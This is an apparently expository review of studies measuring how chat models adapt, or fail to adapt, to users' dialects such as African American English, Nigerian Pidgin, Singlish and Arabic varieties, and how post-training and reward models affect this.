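The chatbots also failed to match kinds of language other than AAE. Their ratios for informal Standard English were low, at 0.053 or less, and most of the British spelling disappeared. Formal requests were different, at least for OLMo-2-7B, whose ratio after preference optimization was 0.141 for formality and 0.009 for informality. Much of what looks like a response to dialect may therefore be a general tendency to write in a careful, standard style.

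Nigerian Pidgin is an exception to this pattern. All five chatbots used some Pidgin in their replies without being told to, and about half of the difference between the requests reappeared in Kimi's replies. The features counted include general vocabulary and grammatical words such as "don", which marks a completed action, much like "done" in AAE. For example, "I don chop" means "I have eaten".

This result shows that chatbots don't answer every dialect in the standard variety. Post-training doesn't make standard replies inevitable, since all five chatbots had gone through it. Low prestige can't be the whole explanation either. Before their main experiments, Kou and colleagues used studies of language attitudes to rank the varieties by prestige, and placed Nigerian Pidgin in the same bottom group as AAE and Singlish.

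The size of the contrast is less certain. The Pidgin and AAE ratios use different methods, but both methods give similar results for AAE, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain the contrast. The feature lists also differ, because the Pidgin list includes general vocabulary and the AAE list used for default replies does not. But the Singlish list includes vocabulary too, and every chatbot's ratio was much lower for Singlish than for Pidgin.

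One possible explanation is that the chatbots treat Pidgin as a separate language, as many linguists do. Chatbots normally answer a French question in French, and they may be doing the same with Pidgin. Kou and colleagues did not test this. If this explanation is right, the Pidgin result is weak evidence of how chatbots would handle a variety closer to Standard English.

Adaptation to Pidgin also varied widely between models. Kimi's ratio was more than four times GPT-5.3-chat's, and the smaller open models barely adapted. Among these, the highest ratio after post-training in the researchers' full results is 0.061, for Qwen3.8-27B, although their text gives the maximum as 0.046. Both figures are well below any deployed chatbot's ratio, so a finding about small open models may not hold for the products people use.

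### The same model in a transcript

De Timmerman and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they had it continue interview transcripts instead of answering users. AAE features appeared in its turns roughly a third to half as often as in the human speakers' turns. As a chatbot, it showed almost no adaptation to AAE. A model's use of dialect may therefore depend heavily on the role the prompt gives it, and a model that writes Standard English as an assistant may use some dialect when it writes as a speaker.

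The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies report different measures and De Timmerman and colleagues counted null copulas, which Kou and colleagues could not detect reliably. To test the effect of the role, a study would need to present the same messages in a chat and in a transcript, and count the same features in both.

In the transcript results, dialect use also varied widely between excerpts. The researchers generated 50 continuations of each of their 100 excerpts. With reasoning, Gemini used AAE for only 37 excerpts, and for half of those it did so in no more than 2 of the 50 continuations. For a handful of excerpts, though, at least one model used AAE in 46 to 49 continuations. A tester who tried only a few conversations could easily conclude that a model never uses AAE, or that it always does.

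### Copying style but not grammar

Chatbots can be very responsive to how their users write, so the AAE result needs explaining. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied real conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs. The English sample contained 5,000 conversations of two to ten exchanges each.

The convergence score measures how much more often a kind of word appears in replies to messages that contain it than in all replies. If 40% of all ChatGPT's replies included a negative word such as "not", but 61% of its replies to messages with a negative word did, the score would be 0.21. Blevins calculated scores for common function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, and for 100 frequent nouns. Scores for conversations between people provided a baseline.

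| Who is adapting | Function words, average | Negative words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | -0.005 | 0.132 |
| People in technical support chats | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.011 to 0.012 | 0.103 to 0.104 |

ChatGPT adapted its use of function words about twice as much as its users did, and its use of nouns three times as much. It also adapted more than its users in the seven other languages tested, including Russian, Turkish and Chinese. Blevins calls this over-convergence, because ChatGPT matched its partners more closely than people match theirs.

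Some of this may have little to do with style. A reply to a question about a contract will contain the word "contract", and an improved version of a user's letter will keep most of its nouns. Length could also matter. If long messages tend to get long replies, both are more likely to contain any given word, which would raise the score even if the user's wording had no effect on the model's.

The logs come from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which retained only 3% of the AAE features in Fleisig and colleagues' messages. Both results could plausibly hold for GPT-3.5 because the two studies measure different things. For example, a model might answer the message "My laptop be shutting off in the middle of meetings, and I ain't got no warranty" with "If your laptop keeps shutting off and you don't have any warranty, check the fan first."

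The reply repeats the user's nouns "laptop" and "warranty". Like the message, it also contains a negative word, which counts toward convergence on negation. But it replaces "be shutting off" with "keeps shutting off" and "ain't got no" with "don't have any". The reply would therefore score as a close match on a measure of style but as no match on a measure of dialect.

A model can easily repeat a user's topic and vocabulary without copying the grammar that distinguishes their dialect. A useful answer normally has to mention what the user asked about, and it will also contain pronouns, articles and negative words, which African American English and Standard English mostly share. But the model can express the same meaning just as completely without dialect grammar.

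Kou and colleagues applied a standard measure of function-word matching to OLMo-2-7B's replies in their own data and found that the scores for AAE and Standard English requests differed by no more than 0.002. The model replied in Standard English in both cases, so its grammar matched that of only one group of users, but the measure did not detect this difference.

Telling OLMo-2-7B to match the user's style and register helped more with spelling than with dialect. Its ratio for British spelling rose from 0.058 to 0.104, while its ratio for AAE rose only from 0.001 to 0.003. The model evidently could follow the instruction to some extent, but it hardly did so for AAE grammar.

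Earlier work on open models suggests that training a model as an assistant affects some ways of matching another speaker's language more than others. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 replace one speaker's turns in existing dialogues, including film scripts and radio interviews. The models often matched the other speaker more closely than the original human turns did. Versions trained to follow instructions generally matched less closely than versions that were only pretrained, but they repeated more proper nouns than people did.

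### An Arabic chatbot with conflicting results

Evidence from Arabic is harder to interpret. In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, Nacar (2025) used the public service HUMAIN Chat to test a model developed in Saudi Arabia specifically for Arabic. The 23 prompts covered dialects, reasoning, safety and other topics, and Nacar submitted each one five times. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the 115 responses from 1 to 5.

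Responses for Egyptian Arabic and two Saudi dialects, Najdi and Hijazi, received perfect scores for dialect fidelity, but Nacar's descriptions of them conflict with those scores. The model often answered a Najdi question about the weather in Riyadh with a summary in English. It answered a Hijazi question about the day's news in Jeddah with long bulletins in Modern Standard Arabic. It often responded to an Egyptian greeting, roughly "How's it going, my friend?", by introducing itself formally in Modern Standard Arabic.

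The scoring rule may explain part of the conflict. It defined dialect fidelity as correct use of the requested dialect, but these prompts were written in dialect without requesting one. A judge could have decided that the model couldn't make a dialect error, or given it credit for understanding the question. Nacar reports that a human review of some responses largely agreed with the automated scores, but this doesn't explain how a reply in English could get a perfect score for Najdi.

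The averages are inconsistent too. The reported overall mean for dialect prompts is 4.21, but the means by dialect are about 3.8 for Egyptian, Najdi and Hijazi, 3.3 for Moroccan and 2.73 for Levantine. However these five numbers are weighted, their average can't exceed about 3.8, so some of the figures must be wrong or come from different calculations.

The described replies are therefore better evidence than the scores, though they cover only a few prompts. News is normally written in Modern Standard Arabic, so the bulletins may reflect the type of text more than the model's response to Hijazi. The English weather reports may come from a search tool. Neither explanation applies to the casual greeting, which most Egyptians would answer in Egyptian Arabic, so it is the clearest example of a model answering dialect in the standard language.

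Readers may not be able to tell from a single fidelity score that a model switched languages entirely. A better test would record the language of each reply before anyone judges its quality. It could then report separately how often the model answered in Egyptian Arabic, Modern Standard Arabic or English, and how natural the Egyptian replies were.

### What "resistance" means

A model shows resistance to a dialect if, across many replies to messages in that dialect, it uses the dialect's features far less often than speakers would in similar replies, and hardly more often than when it answers Standard English. "Resistance" describes this pattern, which doesn't by itself show that the model can't write the dialect, refuses to, or intends to avoid it.

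A model that doesn't use a dialect by default may still be able to, so showing that it can't requires separate evidence. OLMo-2-7B, for example, almost never used AAE by default but could produce it when asked. A model that answered a speaker of Meenzerisch in Standard German might appear to follow the same pattern, but Bui and colleagues' tests suggest that it would lack most of the vocabulary it needed to reply in the dialect.

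Calling the pattern a refusal would also be misleading, because nobody in a dialect-input test asks the model to answer in AAE, and the model usually answers the question it was given. The replies don't reveal an intention either. Kou and colleagues borrow ideas from research on why people adapt their speech to one another, but they explicitly make no claim about what models intend.

Resistance also has to be described for a specific model, variety and situation. Kimi-K2.5 strongly resisted AAE but resisted Nigerian Pidgin much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used more AAE when continuing an interview than one would expect from its chat replies.

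## Why a requested dialect is weak evidence of spontaneous use

Convincing AAE written at a tester's request is weak evidence that a model uses AAE in everyday conversation. The argument for this has three premises.

1. A requested-dialect test shows what a model writes when a prompt tells it to use a dialect.
2. The claim of interest is about what the model writes when no prompt tells it to.
3. The instruction itself changes what the model writes.

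If all three are true, a score obtained on request may overstate how much dialect the model uses in everyday replies.

The first premise is true almost by definition, but it covers only how the model responds to the one instruction tested. Another wording might have produced more or less dialect.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what the tester wants to know. If a company puts "Reply in Egyptian Arabic" in its chatbot's system prompt, a test that requests the dialect is direct evidence about what all its users will read. The argument applies only to conclusions about replies written without such an instruction.

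The third premise is an empirical claim. A tester can check it by sending a model the same messages with and without the instruction.

### The same messages with and without a request

Kou and colleagues made this comparison for three post-trained open models. For each dialect feature, they divided its rate in the replies by its rate in authentic text (tweets for AAE, text messages for Singlish) and capped the ratio at 1. They then averaged the results. A model would score 1 only if it used every feature at least as often as the writers of the authentic text did.

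| Dialect and condition | OLMo-2-7B | Tülu-3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, on request | 0.567 | 0.588 | 0.411 |
| AAE, by default | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Singlish, on request | 0.288 | 0.251 | 0.391 |
| Singlish, by default | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

When instructed to use AAE, OLMo-2 had an AAE score about 63 times its default score, Tülu-3 about 65 times and OLMo-3 about 27 times. This is the most direct evidence for the third premise, because the users' messages were the same and only the instruction differed.

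Measurement error is unlikely to explain gaps this large. People probably use fewer dialect features when giving advice than when tweeting, so even a model that wrote exactly like an AAE speaker might score below 1, but this would lower both the requested and default scores. The researchers reduced the requested scores to allow for their detectors' false hits, which lowered OLMo-2's AAE score from 0.620. They did not reduce the default scores, although their annotators had rejected more than half of the default hits they checked. Correcting the default scores too would probably widen the gap.

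The requested scores also did not predict which model would use the most dialect by default. Tülu-3 used the most AAE on request, but OLMo-3 used the most by default. For Singlish, OLMo-3 used the most on request and Tülu-3 used the most by default. The default scores are so close to zero that their order may be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that the model that uses the most dialect on request will also use the most unasked.

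Kou and colleagues caution that their scores for requested dialect measure ability, not the quality of the replies, since earlier work found that asking a model to imitate a dialect increases stereotyping. The models' ability also fell short of what they had predicted before the experiment, which was that models asked for a dialect would use at least 70% of its features at half the authentic rate or more. No model did so after the correction for false hits. OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 reached half the authentic rate for three of five AAE features, and OLMo-3 for two.

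Less explicit instructions seem to have had much less effect. Telling OLMo-2 that it was an assistant from the African American community raised its convergence ratio for AAE from 0.001 to only 0.008. But the model had the same instruction when it answered Standard English messages, so the ratio can't show whether it wrote more AAE to everyone.

### Arabic dialects in AL-QASIDA

Arabic speakers grow up with a local dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic later, mostly at school. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tested whether models could write the dialects of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Palestine, Sudan, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco. AMIYA, a shared task in which teams train or adapt models for Arabic dialects, has since adopted it to evaluate entries.

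The researchers tested nine models. Six were the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Command-R and Command-R+. The others were GPT-4o and two models specialized in Arabic, AceGPT and SILMA. Newer models have superseded all nine, so the results are now more useful for comparing kinds of test than for judging what current models can do.

One set of prompts was a requested-dialect test, made up of ordinary chatbot requests in English that also asked for a reply in a named dialect. The other was a dialect-input test, with prompts that were written in dialect and did not ask for a dialect reply. To make the dialect prompts, the researchers inserted travel phrases, encyclopedia sentences, tweets and song lyrics into instructions such as "Write a story beginning with this line," which native speakers had translated into each dialect.

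To score a reply, the researchers used two classifiers. One estimates how dialectal the text is, from 0 for pure Modern Standard Arabic to 1 for pure dialect. The other estimates the probability that the text is in the variety of the intended country. Multiplying the two gives the ADI2 score:

ADI2 = dialectness × probability of the intended country's variety

For example, a reply with a dialectness of 0.8 and a 0.5 probability of being Egyptian scores 0.40. A reply in pure Modern Standard Arabic scores 0, and a fluent Moroccan reply to an Egyptian prompt scores close to 0.

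A good reply can get a low ADI2 score because many sentences are equally natural in neighbouring countries. If the second classifier split its probability evenly between Syria, Jordan and Palestine, a perfect Syrian reply would score only 0.33. Robinson and colleagues therefore also report a regional version of the score that adds up the probabilities for neighbouring countries.

The models did badly on both sets of prompts. On the dialect prompts, almost all ADI2 scores were below 0.5. On the English requests, GPT-4o was the only model to score above 0.13, and it did so for only half the dialects. The models usually failed by replying in Modern Standard Arabic rather than in the wrong dialect.

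Some of those standard replies were reasonable. One of the eight instructions asked for an essay exam question, which an Egyptian teacher would probably write in Modern Standard Arabic even if a colleague had asked for it in Egyptian.

Two native speakers of Egyptian Arabic and one of Syrian Arabic also rated output from GPT-4o and both versions of Command-R+ for fluency, dialect, and how well it did what the user asked. The five-point dialect scale ran from 1 (entirely standard or clearly the wrong dialect) through 3 (a mixture) to 5 (a highly characteristic example of the right dialect). GPT-4o and the post-trained Command-R+ wrote fluently and generally did what users asked, but mostly not in the right dialect. Their average dialect ratings combine replies to dialect prompts with translations into a named dialect, so the averages can't show how much asking for a dialect mattered.

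### When a request understates dialect use

The base models failed the English requests entirely but did comparatively well on the dialect prompts, where the base version of Command-R+ was among the best three models and the base version of Command-R came next. Base models just continue their prompt, and an English request, unlike a prompt in Egyptian Arabic, gives them no Egyptian text to continue.

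Part of this success came from repetition, because base models often copied the prompt, and a copy of an Egyptian sentence is also in Egyptian. The researchers removed copies before calculating ADI2, although slightly altered ones could have remained. The human raters did see the copies, and under their guidelines copying need not lower the dialect rating, so Robinson and colleagues attribute part of the base Command-R+ model's higher dialect ratings to repetition. Its replies were also less fluent and often failed to do what the user asked, so few users would have preferred them.

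The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 is a more convincing example, because its developers trained it to follow instructions. It failed the English requests as completely as the base models did, yet it was one of the three best models on the dialect prompts. Its replies to prompts containing Egyptian tweets had an average dialectness of 61.4%, the highest in the evaluation. The researchers recommended Llama for people who write in dialect, but GPT-4o for people who ask in English for Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. A developer who chose a model based on the English requests would have chosen the wrong one for users who write in their own dialect.

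A model can therefore score higher on spontaneous use of a dialect than it does when asked for that dialect. This doesn't show that asking makes models use the dialect less, because the two sets of prompts also differed in language and content. Llama, for example, may have failed because the requests were in English.

*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by using AL-QASIDA's dialect prompts with and without an explicit instruction. It tested two post-trained models built for Arabic, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, on 300 prompts per dialect. The table gives the ADI2 scores.

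| Dialect | ALLaM, no instruction | ALLaM, instruction | Fanar, no instruction | Fanar, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.306 | 0.631 | 0.018 | 0.383 |
| Moroccan | 0.168 | 0.518 | 0.025 | 0.345 |
| Saudi | 0.036 | 0.194 | 0.004 | 0.028 |
| Syrian | 0.094 | 0.260 | 0.006 | 0.158 |

The instruction raised all eight scores, so here the requested test overstated how much dialect the models wrote unasked. Elozeiri and colleagues point out that ADI2 ignores coherence, so garbled dialect could also raise the score. They therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the replies for fluency, coherence and dialect authenticity. The average rating rose in seven of the eight cases and fell slightly for Fanar's Saudi replies. More authentic dialect would raise this average by itself, but the instruction doesn't seem to have ruined the replies.

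The effect of the instruction varied widely. For Egyptian, it roughly doubled ALLaM's score but multiplied Fanar's by 21. With the instruction, Fanar scored higher for Egyptian (0.383) than ALLaM did for Syrian (0.260), although without it Fanar's Egyptian score was only about a fifth of ALLaM's Syrian score. A tester therefore can't estimate spontaneous use by reducing a requested score by a standard proportion.

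### How weak the evidence is

Writing a dialect on request is still some evidence that a model uses it spontaneously, because a model that can't write the dialect at all will never use it unasked. The more often models that never use the dialect unasked can write it on request, the weaker this evidence is.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 out of 1,000 models use a dialect unasked. 90 of these also produce it on request, as do 540 of the other 900. In total, 630 models produce the dialect on request, and 90 of them (14%) also use it unasked. Learning that a model produces the dialect on request therefore raises the chance that it uses the dialect unasked only slightly, from 10% to 14%.

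Failing the test would be more informative than passing it. Of the 370 models that fail, only 10, or about 3%, use the dialect unasked. But if the request is a poor one, as the English requests were for Llama, more models that use the dialect unasked will fail, and a failure will be weaker evidence that a model doesn't use it.

### Why testing only unasked use is not enough

If users rarely ask for a dialect, testers could measure only spontaneous use. That would be enough to learn what a chatbot's users currently receive. But testers could not tell from a score of zero whether the model is unable to write the dialect or can write it but defaults to the standard variety.

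If a model can write a dialect but doesn't use it unprompted, a sentence in the system prompt may be enough to change that. The same sentence would do little for a model that hasn't learned the dialect's words, as with the dialect of Mainz.

A request can help tell these cases apart, but one failed request doesn't prove inability. Robinson and colleagues include a conversation in which one of them tried to get GPT-4o to speak Egyptian Arabic. It took seven user messages (14 turns in total). The user wrote in Egyptian throughout and first asked for it explicitly in the third message. The reply began with three dialectal words and then switched to Modern Standard Arabic.

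Two messages later, after the user complained again, GPT-4o offered to speak Egyptian, but made the offer entirely in Modern Standard Arabic. The user eventually listed some of the standard words it had been using and asked once more. The next reply had a dialectness of 75%, and the user was satisfied. This is one conversation with an old model, but it shows that a tester who gave up after the first few requests would have been wrong to conclude that GPT-4o couldn't write Egyptian.

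A model given examples can show an ability that it doesn't show when simply asked. Robinson and colleagues gave the post-trained Command-R+ five example prompts with replies in the right dialect. Its ADI2 scores rose in every genre they tested, for both the English requests and the dialect prompts. Developers can easily apply this remedy by putting the examples in front of every conversation, but the replies would then no longer be clear evidence of spontaneous use.

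The published version of *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that models are "reluctant to generate" dialect, not that they write it badly. "Reluctant" is best read as describing how the models reply, since the study doesn't show why they reply that way. In the human ratings, replies that were more dialectal were not significantly less fluent. This only weakly supports the conclusion, because each average was based on only 50 prompts and the post-trained models wrote little strong dialect to rate. Command-R+ improved when given five examples, which is better evidence that it had more ability than its ordinary replies showed.

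Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also test for ability without putting a request or examples in the prompt. Elozeiri and colleagues ran paired sentences in dialect and Modern Standard Arabic through each model and calculated the average difference in its activations. They then added this difference to the model's activations while it generated the first 30 tokens of a reply. Fanar's ADI2 score for Egyptian rose from 0.018 to 0.384, almost exactly its score with the explicit instruction.

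This suggests that Fanar could already write a fair amount of Egyptian Arabic but normally didn't. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the added difference came from up to 12,000 pairs of sentences and may have supplied some information about the dialect itself. Outsiders also can't use this method on most commercial chatbots, whereas anyone can type a request.

### Reading the two tests together

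The table shows how to interpret the four possible combinations of results. Each cell includes an example from the studies above.

| | Uses the dialect unasked | Does not use it unasked |
|---|---|---|
| **Produces it on request** | The model can write the dialect and uses it without being told to. *ALLaM in Egyptian: ADI2 of 0.631 on request, 0.306 unasked.* | The model can write at least some of the dialect but defaults to another variety. *OLMo-2-7B in AAE: 0.567 of the authentic rate on request, 0.009 unasked.* |
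| **Does not produce it on request** | The request failed, not necessarily the model's ability. Check that the unasked dialect isn't copied from the prompt. *Llama 3.1 in AL-QASIDA.* | The model may be unable to write the dialect, or may need a better request. *Fanar in Saudi Arabic: ADI2 of 0.028 on request, 0.004 unasked.* |

If a model produces the dialect in neither test, the tester should try again before concluding that it can't. The new request could be written in the dialect or include a few examples. If the model then produces the dialect, its result belongs in the cell above, with OLMo-2's. Fanar's Saudi score reached only 0.010 even when the researchers altered its internal activity, which makes inability more likely but doesn't prove it.

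Even if a model uses the dialect in both tests, the tester still needs a no-cue test to show that the model is adapting to its users.

The table also turns continuous scores into a yes or a no. ALLaM's unasked score of 0.306 could count as either, depending on where the tester sets the threshold. The tester should choose the threshold before seeing the results and base it on how much speakers use the dialect in similar replies. Both tests should also use the same messages and the same measure. Otherwise a model could end up in a different cell because one set of prompts was in English, or because one set asked for exam questions and the other for stories.

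## Why chat models return to the standard variety

OLMo-2-7B can write AAE on request, so inability can't fully explain its standard replies. The cause could lie at any stage of its training. Pretraining text may contain little dialect, fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate replies that are mostly in the standard variety, and preference optimization may make dialect even less likely. Some developers release a copy of their model after each stage, which lets researchers see at which stage its replies change.

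### Before post-training

If pretraining text contained little AAE, a base model should find AAE hard to predict. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested this on nine base models, using reasoning problems written in both AAE and Standard English. The models typically gave each piece of AAE text about 57% of the probability they gave Standard English text, a gap of 0.56 nats (units of natural logarithm). The genre may explain part of this gap, since few people write logic puzzles in AAE, but in a wider set of models the gap was larger for tweets, where AAE is common. Elle did not count the AAE in any pretraining collection, so its scarcity there is an inference.

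Base models match AAE to some extent, depending on how the tester presents the text. Kou and colleagues gave the OLMo-2-7B base model real AAE tweets and their Standard English translations in three formats. They then calculated the convergence ratio, the share of the difference between the inputs that reappears in the output. The ratio was 0.080 when the model just continued the text, 0.150 when the text had chat turn markers, and only 0.003 when an introduction described a conversation with "a helpful assistant". The other three base models tested this way also had their lowest ratios with that introduction.

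The model may therefore already associate assistants with Standard English after pretraining. Or, without the introduction, it may continue writing as the user, much as AL-QASIDA's base models continued their Arabic prompts. In either case, post-training removed most of the matching seen in the other formats. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratio for the tweets was 0.008.

### Convergence at each stage

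Kou and colleagues followed ten series of open models: four sizes of OLMo-2, two of OLMo-3, two of Tülu-2, and one each of Tülu-3 and Zephyr. The table shows the convergence ratios for OLMo-2-7B on their machine-converted requests. The base model's figures come from the "helpful assistant" format.

| Stage | British spelling | Informal Standard English | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.171 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
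| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| Preference optimization | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.060 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

British spelling declined during fine-tuning and again during preference optimization, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers barely changed it. AAE was already rare in the base model, which had an AAE ratio of only 0.022 even when it simply continued the converted requests.

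Preference optimization lowered convergence to informal Standard English in all ten series and to British spelling in nine. In the exception, OLMo-3.1-32B, the spelling ratio barely changed, from 0.075 to 0.078.

The effect of fine-tuning is harder to measure because the prompt format changes at the same time. OLMo-2-7B's base ratio for informal English was 0.023 with the introduction but 0.413 with chat markers, so fine-tuning either raised the ratio slightly or nearly eliminated it, depending on which base figure is used. Kou and colleagues counted a decline only if it appeared in all three formats. By that standard, fine-tuning lowered convergence to British spelling in three of the six series they could check, and to informal English in three as well.

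In all ten series, chat models' matching of British spelling and informal Standard English fell toward the near-zero level for stigmatized varieties such as AAE and Singlish, narrowing the gap. In all seven series with a released base model, the larger drop came at fine-tuning. The researchers had expected chat models to keep matching the more prestigious ways of writing but not the stigmatized varieties, and they had expected preference optimization to widen this gap the most.

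Another prediction was that dialect users would get more formal replies than people who wrote equally informal Standard English. After preference optimization, replies to dialect users were slightly less formal in 19 of 24 comparisons and more formal in none. Post-training seems to have moved replies to everyone toward one standard style, rather than making replies to AAE speakers especially formal.

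### What a training update favours

Two models can answer everyone in Standard English even if one came much closer to using the user's dialect. To detect such differences, Kou and colleagues compared the probabilities of two replies before and after a training stage. One reply is in Standard English and mentions "your sister, who keeps dragging you" to the movies. The other is identical except for dialect features, such as "keep" instead of "keeps". The invented figures below show how one stage might change the two replies' log-probabilities per token (a token is a word or piece of a word).

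| | After an AAE request | After a Standard English request |
|---|---|---|
| Change for the AAE reply | -0.10 | -0.07 |
| Change for the standard reply | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| AAE change minus standard change | -0.12 | -0.10 |

The researchers subtract the second column's result from the first and call the difference the matching bonus. Here it is -0.02, because training lowered the likelihood of the AAE reply for both users, but slightly more for the one who wrote in AAE. The subtraction removes any general shift toward or away from dialect, leaving only the effect of the user's own variety.

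The matching bonus from preference optimization was negative for AAE in nine of the ten series. For OLMo-2-7B it was -0.018, while the bonus for British spelling was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. In all ten series, the update favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish. After adjustment for the length of each reply and how likely it had been before the update, the average bonus for the two spellings exceeded the average for AAE and Singlish by a mean of 0.020 nats per token across the series.

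This doesn't mean the update made British spelling more common, since OLMo-2-7B's convergence to British spelling halved during the same stage. An update can have a matching bonus of zero even if it makes British spelling rarer in replies to everyone, because the bonus only compares users with one another.

Without the adjustment, OLMo-2-32B's result changes sign, from 0.012 to -0.031. That model's update raised the probability of unlikely replies in general, and dialect replies were among the least likely. Kou and colleagues added this comparison after registering their plan. Their registered analysis gave results in the same direction in nine series, but they were clearly above zero in only two.

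The results also do not establish that prestige is the cause. British spelling changes a few letters, whereas AAE features often change the grammar, and an update might affect the two differently for that reason alone. Singlish particles provide some evidence against this explanation. These short words, which often end a sentence, are vocabulary rather than grammar, yet their bonus had the opposite sign from British spelling's in seven of the ten series.

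The preference data contains little evidence that people rejected dialect. Programs detected AAE or Singlish grammar in only 0.81% of the prompts used for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64% of those for Tülu-3, and many of these detections were probably false positives. When a prompt appeared to contain AAE, the preferred and rejected replies usually contained equal amounts of it. Preference optimization therefore mostly used pairs of replies that were both in the standard variety. It may have reduced dialect by rewarding other qualities associated with standard prose, but Kou and colleagues did not identify those qualities.

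### Whether reward models penalize dialect

Some developers use preference pairs to train a reward model that scores replies, then train the chat model to produce replies with high scores. If the reward model gives dialect low scores, this training could make the chat model use less dialect, even if no person ever rejected a dialect reply.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for this bias. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a pair of replies, from a standard benchmark and used programs to convert the prompts and replies into AAE. They report score differences as Cohen's d, which expresses an average difference in standard deviations.

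All 17 models scored AAE replies lower than Standard English replies to the same prompt, even when the prompt was in AAE. The penalty for dialect ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 with AAE prompts and from 0.39 to 0.96 with Standard English prompts. For 13 models it was slightly smaller with AAE prompts, but it stayed well above zero for all 17.

One of the 17, Tülu-2-7B, is also among Kou and colleagues' ten series. It has no separate reward model, so Mire and colleagues scored each reply by how much preference optimization had raised its probability, the same measure on which the matching bonus is based. The penalty for AAE was larger after an AAE prompt (0.45) than after a Standard English one (0.40), which agrees with the small negative bonus that Kou and colleagues found for the same model.

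The poor quality of the converted text weakens this evidence. One converted reply spells "upload" as "uploat", and AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated the naturalness of the spelling program's output at only 3.01 out of 5. A reward model that scores the original higher may be penalizing strange spelling as much as dialect.

Results for human-written AAE were much less consistent. Mire and colleagues used models to score 2,365 texts, mostly tweets, alongside Standard English versions written by people. Six models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of Standard English to 0.65 in favour of AAE. Tülu-2-7B, which had given converted AAE lower scores, showed an effect of 0.49 in favour of human-written AAE. These texts weren't replies to anything, so the models scored them with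 an empty prompt. Neither test used natural AAE replies to real questions, the case most relevant to developers.

Elle tested ten other reward models by changing the dialect of a reasoning problem while keeping the answer the same. The effects were small, at no more than 0.25 standard deviations. Scores were higher with Standard English for programming problems, but with AAE for logic and planning problems. Since the answers never changed, this test can't show whether the models penalize replies in dialect.

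Elle also had the models score single words and word fragments as answers to a question about "the greatest thing ever". Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored an average of 0.27 standard deviations higher than those found only in the Standard English texts, such as "calculate". This is evidence against a simple penalty on dialect words. But "calculate" is an odd answer to that question in any dialect, so the difference may reflect meaning more than dialect.

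### Casual questions to models trained on dialect

If chat models default to the standard variety because their training data contains too little dialect, adding dialect should change that default. *DiaLLM* tested this with versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The researchers first continued pretraining on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English. They then fine-tuned some versions on ordinary replies and others on replies that a program had converted into Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

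The researchers asked the models 25 casual questions, such as "What's a good comfort meal after a rough day?" Only one question contains dialect cues ("reckon" and "mates"), so dialect in the answers to the other 24 reflects a learned default rather than adaptation to the user.

Indian English features were nearly absent in the original models and remained so after the extra pretraining and after ordinary fine-tuning. They increased sharply only after fine-tuning on dialect replies. The extra pretraining was therefore not enough, although it included only about 1.6 million tokens of Indian English. The replies a model learns to imitate seem to have mattered more.

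The pattern is much less clear for the other varieties. Of the answers from models trained to use Indian English, 37.7% contained a recognizable dialect feature, compared with 10.0% for Northern British English and 3.3% for Australian English. The true shares are probably higher, because the detectors favoured precision over catching every feature.

The researchers next tried to strengthen the dialect with three training methods. One was direct preference optimization, which used pairs of replies and trained the model to prefer the dialect reply over the standard one. The other two, GRPO and GSPO, had the model write four replies to each prompt and made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Most of the score came from a classifier that estimated how likely a reply was to contain each feature on a list, and the rest was for preserving the meaning.

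GRPO produced the highest feature reward in all three model families, but not the most visible dialect. In Qwen's answers, a separate program found 2.34 dialect features per 1,000 tokens after dialect fine-tuning but only 0.87 after GRPO. The reward adds up the classifier's probabilities for many features, so a reply might score higher by slightly raising several of them without clearly using any feature.

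Two annotators per variety compared Llama's answers after each method, and they didn't find the GRPO answers the most dialectal either. They most often picked preference optimization for Indian English (50% of choices) and Northern British English (52%), and GSPO for Australian English (36%). With three options, 36% is close to chance, and the two annotators for each variety agreed on only 12% to 40% of the questions. These judgments are too noisy to rank the methods reliably, but they don't suggest that the extra reward made the dialect more convincing.

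### Adding dialect to preference training

Kou and colleagues tested the effect of preference data by retraining OLMo-2-1B from its fine-tuned version. They used 120,000 of the model's original preference pairs and added new ones in which the user wrote in AAE or Singlish. In each new pair, the preferred reply used the user's dialect and the rejected reply was the Standard English original of that reply. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same number of extra pairs, but with both replies in Standard English.

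The researchers kept some dialect features out of the new pairs to check whether the model had learned more than a list of forms. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on convergence for these held-out features, although the researchers had predicted a gradual increase with the number of pairs. Even at 20,000 pairs, or 14% of the training data, the gain over the comparison models was only 0.001. A developer who added dialect in proportion to its share of today's prompts would therefore probably see no change.

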